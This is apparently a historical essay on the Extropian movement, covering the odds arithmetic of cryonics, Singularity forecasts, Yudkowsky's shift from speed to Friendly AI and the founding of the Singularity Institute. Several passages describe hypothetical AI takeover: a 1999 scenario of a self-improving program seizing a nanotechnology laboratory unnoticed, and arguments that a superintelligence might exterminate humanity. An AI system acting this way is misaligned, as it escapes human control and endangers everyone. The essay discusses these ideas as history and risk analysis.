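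The idea soon reached a scientific readership. *Physics and life prolongation*, published in *Physics Today* in 1966, argued similarly that reliable freezing would let people benefit from a cure for ageing that came after their deaths, even if they could not predict how fast science would progress.

### Merkle's table and the 150-year trial

By the 1990s the Extropians were presenting Ettinger's argument as a bet. David Krieger's answer on cryonics in Hibbert and colleagues' FAQ begins, "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you," the worst being to die without being frozen.

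Krieger accepted that freezing does damage. He wrote that most of the damage visible under the microscope took the form of large cracks between cells, whose edges fitted together like jigsaw pieces, so machines that worked with molecular precision should be able to put the tissue back together. He was somewhat inconsistent about the odds, calling the chances of such a repair "good" and, a few lines later, "small but finite", but he thought them incomparably better than the zero chance after burial or cremation.

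The FAQ then prints a table of outcomes that Ralph Merkle had popularised. On his website, Merkle gives a version that includes the cost:

| | Cryonics works | Cryonics doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| You sign up | You live | You die and lose the life insurance |
| You do nothing | You die | You die |

The FAQ's version leaves out the life insurance, which most members use to pay for their freezing. Without that cost, signing up is never worse than doing nothing, so nobody needs to estimate the probability of revival. Once the cost is in the table, signing up makes sense only if

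chance of revival × value of the extra life > cost of signing up

Merkle's site quotes Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who in 2013 was paying £25 a month in premiums and noted that a gym would cost him more. Forty years of such premiums come to £12,000. If the chance of revival is 5%, they are worth paying for anyone who values a second life at more than £240,000, but that threshold rises to £12 million if the chance is 0.1%.

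Merkle also described an experiment that would settle whether cryonics works. In the FAQ's version, researchers freeze a group of patients, wait 150 years, and count how many the medicine of that time can revive. People who were not frozen serve as the control group. Merkle writes in *Will Cryonics Work?*, "We have low expectations for the Control Group." The reader has to decide which group to join before anyone knows the result. On Merkle's website the wait is 100 years, and the newer version of the page changes the example year for the results from 2115 to 2125.

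In May 2010 Robert Munafo added a note to the FAQ comparing the table with Pascal's wager, the argument that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should live as a believer. The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* presents the wager in the same kind of table, where a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise, while an unbeliever risks misery. Merkle calls the two arguments "very different" but does not explain why. Other cryonicists minded the comparison less, and a 2018 article in *Cryonics*, the magazine of the cryonics firm Alcor, calls the table "Merkle's Wager".

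Merkle is mostly right that his bet differs from Pascal's. Pascal's argument works for any chance above zero because the reward is infinite. Merkle thinks revival is likely and counts the cost, so his bet is more like agreeing to an experimental operation. Krieger comes closer to Pascal, since he treats any chance above zero as enough.

The table shares one weakness with Pascal's. It includes only one kind of afterlife, but a patient might wake up to something worse than death. Merkle answers that any medicine good enough to revive people could also make them healthy, and that doctors would leave them frozen until it could. This reasonably addresses the fear of waking up old and ill, but not the risk in Hanson's article on uploads that thieves might enslave millions of copies of a stolen mind.

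### What waiting does to the odds

The patient may not notice the wait, but somebody has to keep the tank full. The chance of revival is roughly

(chance the brain's information survives) × (1 − yearly chance of organisational failure)^(years to wait) × (chance that revival is possible and somebody carries it out)

The middle term is the chance that the organisation is still storing the patient when the technology arrives. These illustrative numbers show how it depends on the wait:

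| Yearly chance of failure | After 30 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.0005 |

If the organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If the other two terms are 0.5 each, the chance of revival is about 18% after 30 years and under 6% after 150. The length of the wait therefore matters a good deal, even to someone who is unconscious throughout.

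The early organisations had a failure rate far above 1%. The Cryonics Society of California, which froze James Bedford, relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, and Song and Dever say that families usually stopped after a year or two. The society ran out of money and its patients thawed. Its president, Robert Nelson, was a former television repairman. A court later ordered him and an undertaker who worked with him to pay the families $800,000. Of all the people frozen before 1974, bheater reports, only Bedford is still frozen. If those patients count as the first subjects in Merkle's trial, nearly all of them were lost because they were not kept cold.

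Later organisations asked for the money in advance. Alcor, founded in 1972, invests each patient's payment and uses the interest to pay for storage, as cemeteries do to maintain graves. It has lasted more than fifty years. An organisation with a 5% yearly risk of failure has only an 8% chance of lasting that long, so Alcor's risk is probably lower. But an organisation with a 1% yearly risk has a 61% chance, so Alcor's survival can't show whether a 150-year wait is safe.

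Alcor was also short of money in 1991. That year, Carlos Mondragon told members in *Cryonics* that the organisation was taking in about $19,700 a month for daily operations and spending about $34,400. If it did nothing, it would run out of operating money by March 1992. The separate fund for its 17 frozen patients was solvent, but Alcor also had to pay the staff who looked after them. It had 242 members and needed about 700 to break even. It had also spent more than $100,000 fighting California's health department, which had been trying to close down cryonics in the state since 1981. Alcor cut its travel budget, raised the price of the magazine and eliminated a job.

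Merkle puts the chance that cryonics will work at 85% or higher. Most of the remaining risk is dementia, which may destroy memories before the patient dies. But he assumes reasonably good preservation, no collapse of civilisation, and the arrival of nanotechnology more or less as expected, and he thinks Alcor is unlikely to fail. In effect, he sets the last two terms of the formula close to 1. With 0.85 for the first term, a 1% annual risk of failure over a century for the second, and 0.5 for the third, the result is about 16%.

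He usefully warns that formulas of this kind can count the same risk several times. A sceptic might give civilisation, the cryonics organisation and the money for revival each a 70% chance of lasting, and multiply these to get 34%. But an organisation that has survived must have had a civilisation around it, and probably has some money, so the true figure could be close to 70%. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore estimate each term assuming that the earlier ones have gone well.

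Future intelligence can't help if preservation fails to keep enough information in the brain. At Alcor in the 1980s, Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf tested how quickly a brain deteriorates by varying the delay between a cat's heart stopping and the start of preservation. The brains often looked well preserved under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed extensive damage to the synapses after a delay of only 30 minutes. Merkle is less worried and thinks that delays of up to about 16 hours pose a much smaller risk than delays of several days. They could both be right, since a damaged synapse may still hold enough information for a later repair, but nobody knows how much damage would make repair impossible.

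*Brain Freeze* also describes a method that Aurelia Song developed to protect this information. The method uses a chemical to fix the brain's molecules in place before cooling, and it won two prizes for preserving the brains of a rabbit and a pig in fine detail. Most cryonicists had avoided such chemicals because they knew of no way to reverse the effect and revive an animal. The method therefore raises the first term of the formula and may lower the third, unless the plan is to scan the brain and run it on a computer.

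The third term also depends on whether anyone in the future is willing to try. In *Time Traveling Refugees*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, would insist on having "a rabbit or three" preserved alongside him by the same procedure, so that his rescuers could practise. Writing in *Cryonics* in 1991, Darwin claimed that most cryobiologists, the scientists who study life at low temperatures, did not want cryonics to work. He quoted a 1978 letter from one of them, Harold Meryman, who feared that freezing people would do society far more harm than good.

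### What an early date for machine intelligence changes

Cryonicists needed technology that did not yet exist to repair their patients, and by 1985 *Cryonics* was calling molecular engineering critical to that work. Forecasts of machine intelligence affected the decision to sign up for cryonics because intelligent machines might design the repair tools, or scan the brain and run it without repairing the body at all. Someone frozen in 1998 who accepted the FAQ's date of 2035 for the Singularity would have expected to wait 37 years. If storage had a 1% chance of failing each year, that person had a 69% chance of still being frozen in 2035.

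Kurzweil sees cryonics as a backup in case he dies too soon. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that dying before 2029 "would be a setback". In that case, he would leave instructions for the robots of the post-Singularity world to go through his belongings and scan his frozen body. But he expects to live long enough not to need this, and he has called cryonics his "Plan D".

An early date thus has opposite effects on different people. Imagine a woman of 25 and a man of 70 in 1998, and suppose that the same technology stops ageing and revives the frozen. The man dies at 82 whatever happens. If the technology arrives in 2035, the woman has a 15% chance of dying before then, on average ten years too early. If it arrives in 2148, she dies at 80. With a 1% yearly failure rate and 0.5 for each of the other two terms, these are the chances that signing up saves each of them:

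| Age in 1998 | Technology arrives in 2035 | Technology arrives in 2148 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 10% |
| 70 | 19% | 6% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The early date makes cryonics about three times as valuable to the man, who will die before the technology arrives and would rather have a short wait, but about a third as valuable to the woman, who will probably live to see the technology. A young Extropian who was confident of a Singularity by 2035 had less reason to sign up than one who thought it might take centuries.

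That confidence could also be misplaced. "Cryonics as Plan A", a 2022 article in *Cryonics*, considers a man of 58 who hopes to live until medicine can stop ageing. By the time he is 65, medicine might be delaying his ageing by four months a year, and at 80 he would stop getting any closer to death. But before 2010, American life expectancy had been rising by only about two and a half months a year. If the optimists were right, it should have been rising faster since then. The article therefore treats cryonics as the main plan.

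A cure for ageing could even endanger people who are already frozen. If it came decades before anyone could revive them, healthy people would have little reason to join a cryonics organisation. Storage would then depend on existing funds, with few new members to defend it. This would raise the yearly chance of failure in the formula, even though the patients' prospects would seem to have improved.

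Machines might also decide not to revive anyone. Even a machine that was not hostile might use the building for something else if it did not care about the few hundred frozen bodies inside. At a 1% annual failure rate, cutting the wait from 150 years to 30 makes storage 3.3 times as likely to last through the wait. But if the machines' early arrival also cuts the chance that someone then carries out the revival by more than 70%, such as from 0.5 to below 0.15, the patient would have been better off with slow progress. An article in *Cryonics* (2024) describes a future that leads to either "Deliverance" or "Doomsday", with no lasting third outcome very likely, and notes that people who hope to be revived have a special stake in which one comes.

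Few cryonicists were counting on a quick revival. A letter in *Cryonics* (1998) argued that repairing existing patients would take both nanotechnology and a great deal of knowledge about how brains work. The writer was optimistic about finding freezing methods that the body could recover from by itself, but noted that these would not help people already in the tanks, to whom cryonicists had a responsibility "however long it takes". Wowk (2004), in *Medical Time Travel*, called the prospect of preserving human life for years or decades "still distant". Merkle (2012), in *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor*, considered how to pay for storage that would last at least decades, and some of his colleagues expected centuries.

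### Moravec, Suozzi and the poor uploads

Hans Moravec, whose dates for machine intelligence influenced many Extropians, saw no point in cryonics. More reported this to the Extropians' mailing list in February 1997, after talking to him at a conference. By More's account, Moravec believed that one could find a mind in any object, even a wall or a coffee cup, by interpreting it cleverly enough. The mind would exist even if people never discovered the right interpretation and so could not talk to it. Moravec had already concluded from this that cryonics was pointless, and he now thought the same of uploading.

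More called the position suicidal and wrote, "Beware bad philosophy!" He had a strong case, because if every possible mind already exists in every wall, then treating an infection or looking both ways before crossing the road is as pointless as freezing a brain. Anyone who still does those things needs another reason to reject cryonics. The disagreement was not about dates, since both men expected machines to reach human intelligence.

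In the early 2010s, Kim Suozzi, a 23-year-old with brain cancer, was trying to raise money for her own preservation. A writer who had signed up for cryonics himself interviewed her and argued that if the Singularity came in 2045, as Kurzweil estimated, cryonics patients would not have very long to wait. Suozzi told him that she was interested in cryonics in large part because she found Kurzweil's analysis plausible. Alcor soon agreed to pay the full cost of her preservation.

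One reader of the interview replied that human-level machine intelligence was more likely to arrive near the end of the century, and later gave 2083 as a middle estimate. The reader argued that Kurzweil's shorter-term predictions had fallen short, and that chip features were approaching the size of atoms, which would probably slow the growth of computer power. Software for games, speech and vision was improving, but big innovations did not seem to be coming much faster than before. Others found the estimate astonishingly late, and one of them expected uploads before 2100.

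At a 1% yearly failure rate, a patient stored in 2012 has a 72% chance of still being in storage in 2045 and a 49% chance in 2083. That is a serious drop, but it should not have changed Suozzi's decision, because she thought her chance of survival without cryonics was basically zero. For a healthy 23-year-old, the later date would strengthen the case for signing up, because they would be more likely to die before the technology arrives.

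Hanson forecast an upload economy with subsistence wages, yet he had signed up for cryonics himself. One critic could not understand how he combined the two, because a society in which most people can barely pay for their own existence seems unlikely to spend anything on reviving strangers. An article in *Cryonics* (2017) responded to this kind of future by proposing an "Age of Emp", short for "Empathy", with a smaller population and a better life for each member. The proposal is attractive, but it gives uploads no reason to stop copying themselves when copying is profitable.

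A better answer follows from Hanson's own economics, in which total wealth grows even as wages fall. Reviving a few thousand patients would cost an economy of billions of uploads almost nothing, and the machinery for copying living brains might work on frozen ones. The revived patients would make poor employees. A contract lawyer frozen in 1998 would know only the law of 1998, and no lender would expect her copies to repay a loan. But if she had left money in a trust that grew with the economy, it could pay for her revival and support her afterwards. Without the trust, she would depend on someone's kindness or curiosity.

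## Machine intelligence as the goal above all others

People who signed up for cryonics relied on others to invent the means of revival. Between about 1996 and 2000, a few Extropians concluded that a superintelligent machine would achieve all the movement's other goals, and that they should build it themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 1996 calculation had computer power reaching infinity within four years, did the most to turn this conclusion into a plan with dates and a budget.

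### From a culture to a project

In February 1998, somebody copied Yudkowsky into a discussion among the Extropians about a sceptic's view of their movement. Yudkowsky replied that he no longer subscribed to their list. He thought Extropian culture was useful so far as it improved the public image of technologies such as artificial intelligence and cryonics, attracted recruits and gave researchers psychological support. He drew a diagram in which art, terminology and the mailing list supported "Extropy", which in turn supported the Singularity and its subgoals, including uploading, nanotechnology and survival. He wrote that there were "more efficient paths" for anyone willing to dedicate a whole life to the Singularity.

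Plenty of Extropians would have agreed that their culture existed to serve their hopes for the future. But many had joined through cryonics because they wanted to survive, and Yudkowsky treated survival as a step towards something else.

Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for people who shared this goal on 5 April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, to launch on 11 April. (The charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", but the 11th fell on a Sunday in April.) Extropians had complained that their list had too little about what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list was for business proposals, requests for help and progress reports. Yudkowsky approved each member himself and looked for "time, brains, influence, or money". Since he expected more brains than money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

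The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they had to take any longer discussion back to the Extropians. The restriction made sense for a group that had already chosen its goal, but it also discouraged members from asking whether a superintelligence would treat people well, a question Yudkowsky later decided he had got wrong.

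Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian", and an earlier definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technical progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky narrowed it to people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. They also had to want it for everybody, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind. Yudkowsky had already distinguished Singularitarians from ordinary futurists in June 1999, saying that futurists see possibilities and Singularitarians see goals.

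### One invention that supplies the others

The argument for putting machine intelligence first begins with Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Nanotechnology, a cure for ageing and the repair of frozen brains are all research problems, and a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better at research than people are. On this argument, anyone who wants these things should help build a superintelligence and leave the remaining research to it.

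Nick Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) gave the clearest list of what he expected superintelligence to provide, including space travel, an end to ageing and disease, control over mood, uploading and the revival of cryonics patients. His 1998 survey had not made such hopes depend on superintelligence, but the 2003 paper presented most of them as its products.

*The next 100 months*, a scenario posted to a transhumanist list in late 1999, shows how quickly some people expected machine intelligence to develop. In it, a self-improving program starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning it begins to rewrite itself completely, and nobody outside one room notices. By ten it has taken control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement.

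The argument also affected members' other interests. In June 1999, Brian Atkins, a 25-year-old who hoped to get into space before the Singularity, discussed the idea with Yudkowsky, who replied that even the next galaxy would be too close to watch from safely. Yudkowsky expected uploading around 2040 and thought it ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch. Hanson had argued in 1994 that uploading would be easier, because people can copy a brain without understanding it. Neither man had much evidence, since nobody had uploaded a person or written a mind.

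Politics, which had mattered much to the founders of Extropianism, became a distraction. Yudkowsky adopted what he called Clemmensen's Law, after Dan Clemmensen, who thought the existing political system was good enough to reach the Singularity and that any radical change would probably delay it.

Yudkowsky also had a moral reason to hurry. In his *Principles*, he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he wanted his four living grandparents to be around for what came next. At that rate, about 55 million people die each year. If the Singularity ended death, bringing it forward from 2020 to 2010 would save about 550 million people, far more than any cryonics firm could.

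His commitment went further than saving lives. He wrote that even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one might still be a goal for all humanity to share, because dying to make something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. This argument would have appealed to few of the people who had joined the movement to avoid dying.

### The race with nanotechnology

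In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He therefore wanted a self-improving program finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He distinguished these targets from forecasts of what would happen anyway.

Yudkowsky gave his forecasts in "CRNS" time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other such technology arrived first to speed it up. According to a 1995 article in *Wired*, Drexler expected nanotechnology in 2015. Starting from that date, Yudkowsky made 2012 his own middle estimate, with a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. After some laboratory successes and large investments, he moved the middle estimate to 2010 or earlier.

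His other dates show why he chose artificial intelligence. The last column, which is not his, gives the average speed, compared with the normal pace, that work would need from 2000 onward to finish by 2010.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date at the current pace | Speed needed to finish by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 | 1.5 times normal |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 | 2 times |
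| Devices that link a brain to a computer and raise intelligence | 2020 | 2 times |
| People altered as children, old enough to contribute | 2030 | 3 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 times |

More rational adults could come soonest, but Yudkowsky did not expect them to be superintelligent. Artificial intelligence and brain-computer links had the same date, but he preferred artificial intelligence because money could speed up software much more easily. Reaching his preferred date of 2005 would have meant doing twenty years of work in five.

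He hoped to do it by giving away the core of the program as open-source software, which anyone could use and improve. Businesses would adopt it to find errors in their own programs, and a whole industry would then pay for its development. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep two programmers working for at least three years.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons in the *Principles* for not trying to slow nanotechnology down. If democracies banned it, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. Some transhumanists believed that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that artificial intelligence would wipe people out, so they and the supporters of artificial intelligence would end up sabotaging each other. Politicians who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would move on to regulating artificial intelligence. He also admitted that artificial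 intelligence might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

The prediction of war was less well supported than the dates. Yudkowsky thought nanoweapons lacked the features that discouraged the use of nuclear weapons. But he wrote that he found it hard to picture how the world would descend into chaos, and that he had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each stage.

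If nanotechnology came first anyway, Yudkowsky wanted survival stations in space, so that some people would outlive a war and eventually write the program. But he thought it would help most to design a "brute-force" program in advance and run it on the first computers that assemblers built. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching enormous numbers of possibilities. He compared it to Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. Deep Blue actually examined a tenth as many, but his point still holds. The greater difficulty is that people would probably understand a mind produced this way even less well than one they had designed carefully.

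In 2003, Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about the order, and his reasoning did not depend on 2010 or any other date. He argued that a superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers. Bostrom concluded that they should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care.

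Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity when there is no superintelligence to prevent it, and *s* the chance that superintelligence does so. Then:

chance of survival, nanotechnology first = (1 − *n*) × (1 − *s*)

chance of survival, superintelligence first = 1 − *s*

If *n* is 30% and *s* is 20%, people have a 56% chance of surviving when nanotechnology comes first and an 80% chance when superintelligence does. Superintelligence first always looks better as long as *s* is the same in both orders. But a team racing to beat nanotechnology has less time for safety. If the race raises *s* from 20% to 50%, the chance of survival falls to 50%, which is worse than if nanotechnology had come first. With these numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if *s* stays below 44%. Bostrom's phrase "with great care" therefore matters as much as "as soon as possible", and the two conflict.

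### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had proposed a charity to carry out the plan, but he was extremely reluctant to found it himself and wanted somebody with more talent for running things to do it. On 27 July 2000 he founded it anyway, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its original name as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its early tax filings, the Institute stated its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

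Most of the January plan was soon obsolete. In a note added to the April 2001 copy, Yudkowsky explained that a private team might manage without an open-source project or an industry. He now understood self-improving programs better and thought they might need fewer resources. He hoped the Institute would finish in about 2008, and thought that with a hundred million dollars a year he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity by 2005.

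Early in 2001, Yudkowsky explained why his forecast had moved so much earlier. Nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and a chip that slow would need a massive number of parallel parts just to run a spreadsheet. He inferred that much of the brain's apparent power is used to compensate for slow components. If computing power doubles every two years, the lower estimate brings a forecast forward by 20 to 27 years, which would move his 1996 date for human-equivalent computers from 2035 to between 2008 and 2015.

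The inference is reasonable for a spreadsheet, which does one simple thing after another, but much weaker for face recognition, where a brain may be making good use of all those cells at once.

### From speed to safety

Before 2000 Yudkowsky had given almost no thought to making a superintelligence safe, because he believed he had an argument that this was unnecessary. He later criticised the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). The 1997 version goes as follows. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and it makes no difference what anyone does, so people should act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to discover what the meaning is, which suggests the problem is too hard for human minds. A superintelligence could solve it, and if it then wiped out humanity, that would be because doing so was right.

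Yudkowsky later found many mistakes in this argument. Its first step works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so it does not single out meaninglessness. The worst mistake was his unnoticed assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what people mean by "right" would automatically want to do it. A program could fully understand human morality and still pursue some other goal.

In about 2000, Yudkowsky began to work on "Friendly AI", meaning machines with goals benevolent towards people. At first he treated it as a precaution in case his earlier argument failed. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a technical proposal of nearly 300 pages, he marked the policy of "relinquishment" with a minus sign and that of "selective support" with a plus sign. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he announced that the Institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects,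 but that its long-term purpose was still to bring about the Singularity directly.

The larger change came in 2002, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). Yudkowsky was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with evolution and human intelligence and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. A machine of this kind needs a model of the results of its actions and a way of scoring them. It will then steer towards whatever scores highest, and being intelligent does not make it prefer a good result to a useless one.

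He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would definitely have killed everyone. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of these events, and a reader who had followed his work placed the change about a year earlier. But documents from the time support the general direction of his account. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still thought superintelligence probably implied superior ethics, but he no longer knew whether those ethics would include kindness. In December 2004, he told another mailing list that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He later asked people to treat anything he wrote in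 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

The change made artificial intelligence more important to him, since it could now destroy the world as well as save it, but it weakened the case for hurrying. Suppose that a year's delay leads to 55 million deaths and that six billion people are alive. One percentage point of extinction risk then amounts to 60 million expected deaths, so a year spent on safety is worth it if it reduces the risk by slightly less than one point. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom also counted the enormous number of people who might live if humanity spread through space, and estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. He recognised that people who care mainly about those already alive have a stronger reason to want speed.

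The Institute's public work and wording also changed. In *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced "3 Laws Unsafe", a website timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. That April, the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduced the Institute's introduction to its subject, in which the Institute now expected smarter-than-human intelligence in "the next few years or decades" and again mentioned brain enhancement and direct links to computers as possible routes.

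Yudkowsky was still open to those routes, but they were expensive. In December 2002 he offered his ideas on human enhancement to anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with American drug regulators. A reader quoted the offer in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The Institute's choice of artificial intelligence thus depended partly on what a small charity could afford.

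### The case for doing other things as well

Putting machine intelligence above everything else made sense only if it was fairly close, people could steer it, and no other work could help them sooner.

Yudkowsky's dates were not the best argument for hurrying. He expected artificial intelligence in 2020 without any special effort, and he wanted to hurry because he believed nanotechnology would arrive ten years before it. If the US National Research Council's date of about 2046 for chips with atomic dimensions was closer, artificial intelligence would arrive about 25 years before nanotechnology anyway, and there would have been plenty of time to make it safe.

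Shane Legg, an artificial intelligence researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 post that he expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful machine, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no influence on the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety and building the machine were a single problem, and that researchers could not see what solving it required while they were watching their rivals. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, added that there was no point in getting there faster unless the result would be good.

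Nesov was right about the group's own machine, but his point doesn't resolve Legg's worry about machines built by others. If Legg was correct, a careful group needed some way to influence less careful ones, through persuasion, shared research or law. These are the kind of ordinary political tasks that Singularitarians were supposed to leave alone under Clemmensen's Law.

Yudkowsky's own method for comparing plans also leaves room for other work. In the *Plan*, he proposed multiplying the probability of each future by its value and choosing the action with the highest total, although he said he only ever used the method roughly. In his example, one action leads to the Singularity with a probability of 50% and to nanowar with a probability of 30%. Another gives 45% and 20%. He did not specify the values, so let the Singularity be worth 1, nanowar 0, and a future that has reached neither *m*:

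value of the first action = 0.50 + 0.20 × *m*

value of the second action = 0.45 + 0.35 × *m*

The second action is better whenever *m* is more than a third, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky thought that a world without a Singularity was unstable and would eventually reach one or destroy itself. But if such a world had just a 50% chance of reaching one, *m* would be about a half, and someone who worked only on preventing war would do more good than someone who worked only on artificial intelligence.

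Carl Shulman argued similarly in the same comments that if the danger from artificial intelligence were small enough, money would do more good if spent on asteroids, because people know roughly how likely a large one is to hit the Earth and how to spend money on reducing that danger. From outside the movement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that nanobots, uploading and superintelligence were less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that they did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty and disease. His argument is persuasive if the technologies are a century away, but it would not have persuaded someone who expected them in 2010.

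Bostrom accepted the argument about superintelligence and nanotechnology without making machine intelligence his only cause. In 2005 he was still arguing for longer healthy lives, better memory and more control over mood, though he ranked avoiding human extinction above them all. This seems the more sensible position for a movement. A few specialists could reasonably spend their lives on a neglected problem that might determine humanity's future, but a biologist who studied ageing might not have helped by becoming a mediocre programmer.

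Max More and Yudkowsky were still arguing about these priorities in January 2026, when they met online with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the danger of not using artificial general intelligence, because everyone alive is dying of old age and the technology could help. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for speed in 2000, but he now called Friendly AI a failed project and said that building superintelligence by present methods would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

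## What members believed and ranked highest

Most members of the movement left very little record of what they thought mattered most, and they may have disagreed with essayists such as Yudkowsky and More, who wrote about it publicly at length. Surveys of members began only in 2004, so there is less evidence for the 1990s, and it comes mostly from the magazine, the mailing list and people's memories.

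### Seven forecasters in 1995

The fifteenth issue of *Extropy* (1995) included "Future Forecasts", in which seven people estimated when various advances would arrive. Reboil lists them as Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. Benford was a physicist and novelist, Bridge ran Alcor, Miller designed software, and Szabo wrote for the magazine about space settlement and digital contracts. Cryonics and nanotechnology were well represented, but none of the seven was mainly an artificial intelligence researcher. Hans Moravec and Robin Hanson, who knew that field well and wrote for the magazine, were not on the panel.

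In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) introduced a retrospective on the panel's predictions with two examples, indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", presumably machines that would turn an asteroid into more machines. Neither had arrived by 2026. The examples suggest that the panel was looking forward to much besides machine intelligence, but they don't show that machine intelligence was missing from its list, since anyone introducing such a retrospective would pick the most colourful items.

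At the end of 2024, More reviewed his own hopes in *Talking to My 1980 Self About the Future*. He tells his younger self that there has been "basically zero progress in extending maximum lifespan", although average life expectancy worldwide has risen by ten years. He thinks he will probably need cryonics. He adds that asteroid mining "may not be far off".

In the same essay, More recalls that in the late 1990s "there was a feeling that a Singularity really was near". He attributes this to strong economic growth, a booming stock market, an American budget surplus, faster computers, the Web, the decoding of the human genome and the first cloned mammal, but does not list artificial intelligence. He was writing from memory almost thirty years later, but his list fits the Extropians' use of "Singularity" to mean a peak in technical progress of every kind.

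Tabarrok, who read through the archive of the extropians mailing list, was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about artificial intelligence and human extinction its subscribers had already covered in 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable copy of about 130,000 messages written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Its creator tagged the messages by keyword and names Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, artificial intelligence and politics among the topics.

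Even a full count of those tags would be a poor measure of what members believed. The average author wrote 65 messages, and on most mailing lists a few people write far more than the average while many only read. One enthusiast who posted daily about self-improving programs would outweigh dozens of subscribers who had joined for cryonics and never posted. A count would also give equal weight to messages dismissing the Singularity and messages predicting it.

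### What the official documents asked people to believe

The World Transhumanist Association asked its members to accept very little about machines. Its founding statement, the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, is a short list of principles. It predicts that technology will radically change human life, and mentions ageing, suffering, confinement to the Earth and the limits of human and artificial intellects. It defends people's right to enhance themselves and advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. It does not mention superintelligence, the Singularity, cryonics or nanotechnology, and it gives no dates, so people could support every clause and still disagree about when, or whether, thinking machines would arrive.

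The formal definition of transhumanism in Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), which the association published, concerns people and centres on eliminating ageing and enhancing human abilities. Such hopes are much older than computers. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, asking whether it would be absurd to suppose that death might one day result only from extraordinary accidents.

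In the FAQ's discussion of superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that "many but not all" transhumanists expected it in the first half of the century. He was reporting what members thought, and nobody had to agree in order to belong. He himself thought that hardware equal to the brain would quite likely exist within little more than a couple of decades, but that it was harder to estimate how long the software would take.

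Bostrom gave a more exact date for nanotechnology, reporting a common guess among people who knew the field that the first assembler would be built around 2018, give or take a decade. He thought it could also come much later. By these estimates, nanotechnology would probably come before superintelligence. In his ethics paper of the same year, he argued that this was the more dangerous order.

The FAQ treated cryonics as optional. It said that "by no means" all transhumanists had signed up, though "a significant fraction" had decided that it was worth the cost. Revival might be possible within a few decades, but the FAQ warned that a cryonics contract was far from a guarantee of survival. The Singularity came last of the seven subjects in the chapter on technology. Transhumanists also disagreed about this subject, with some thinking a Singularity likely and others expecting no sudden change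 from artificial intelligence.
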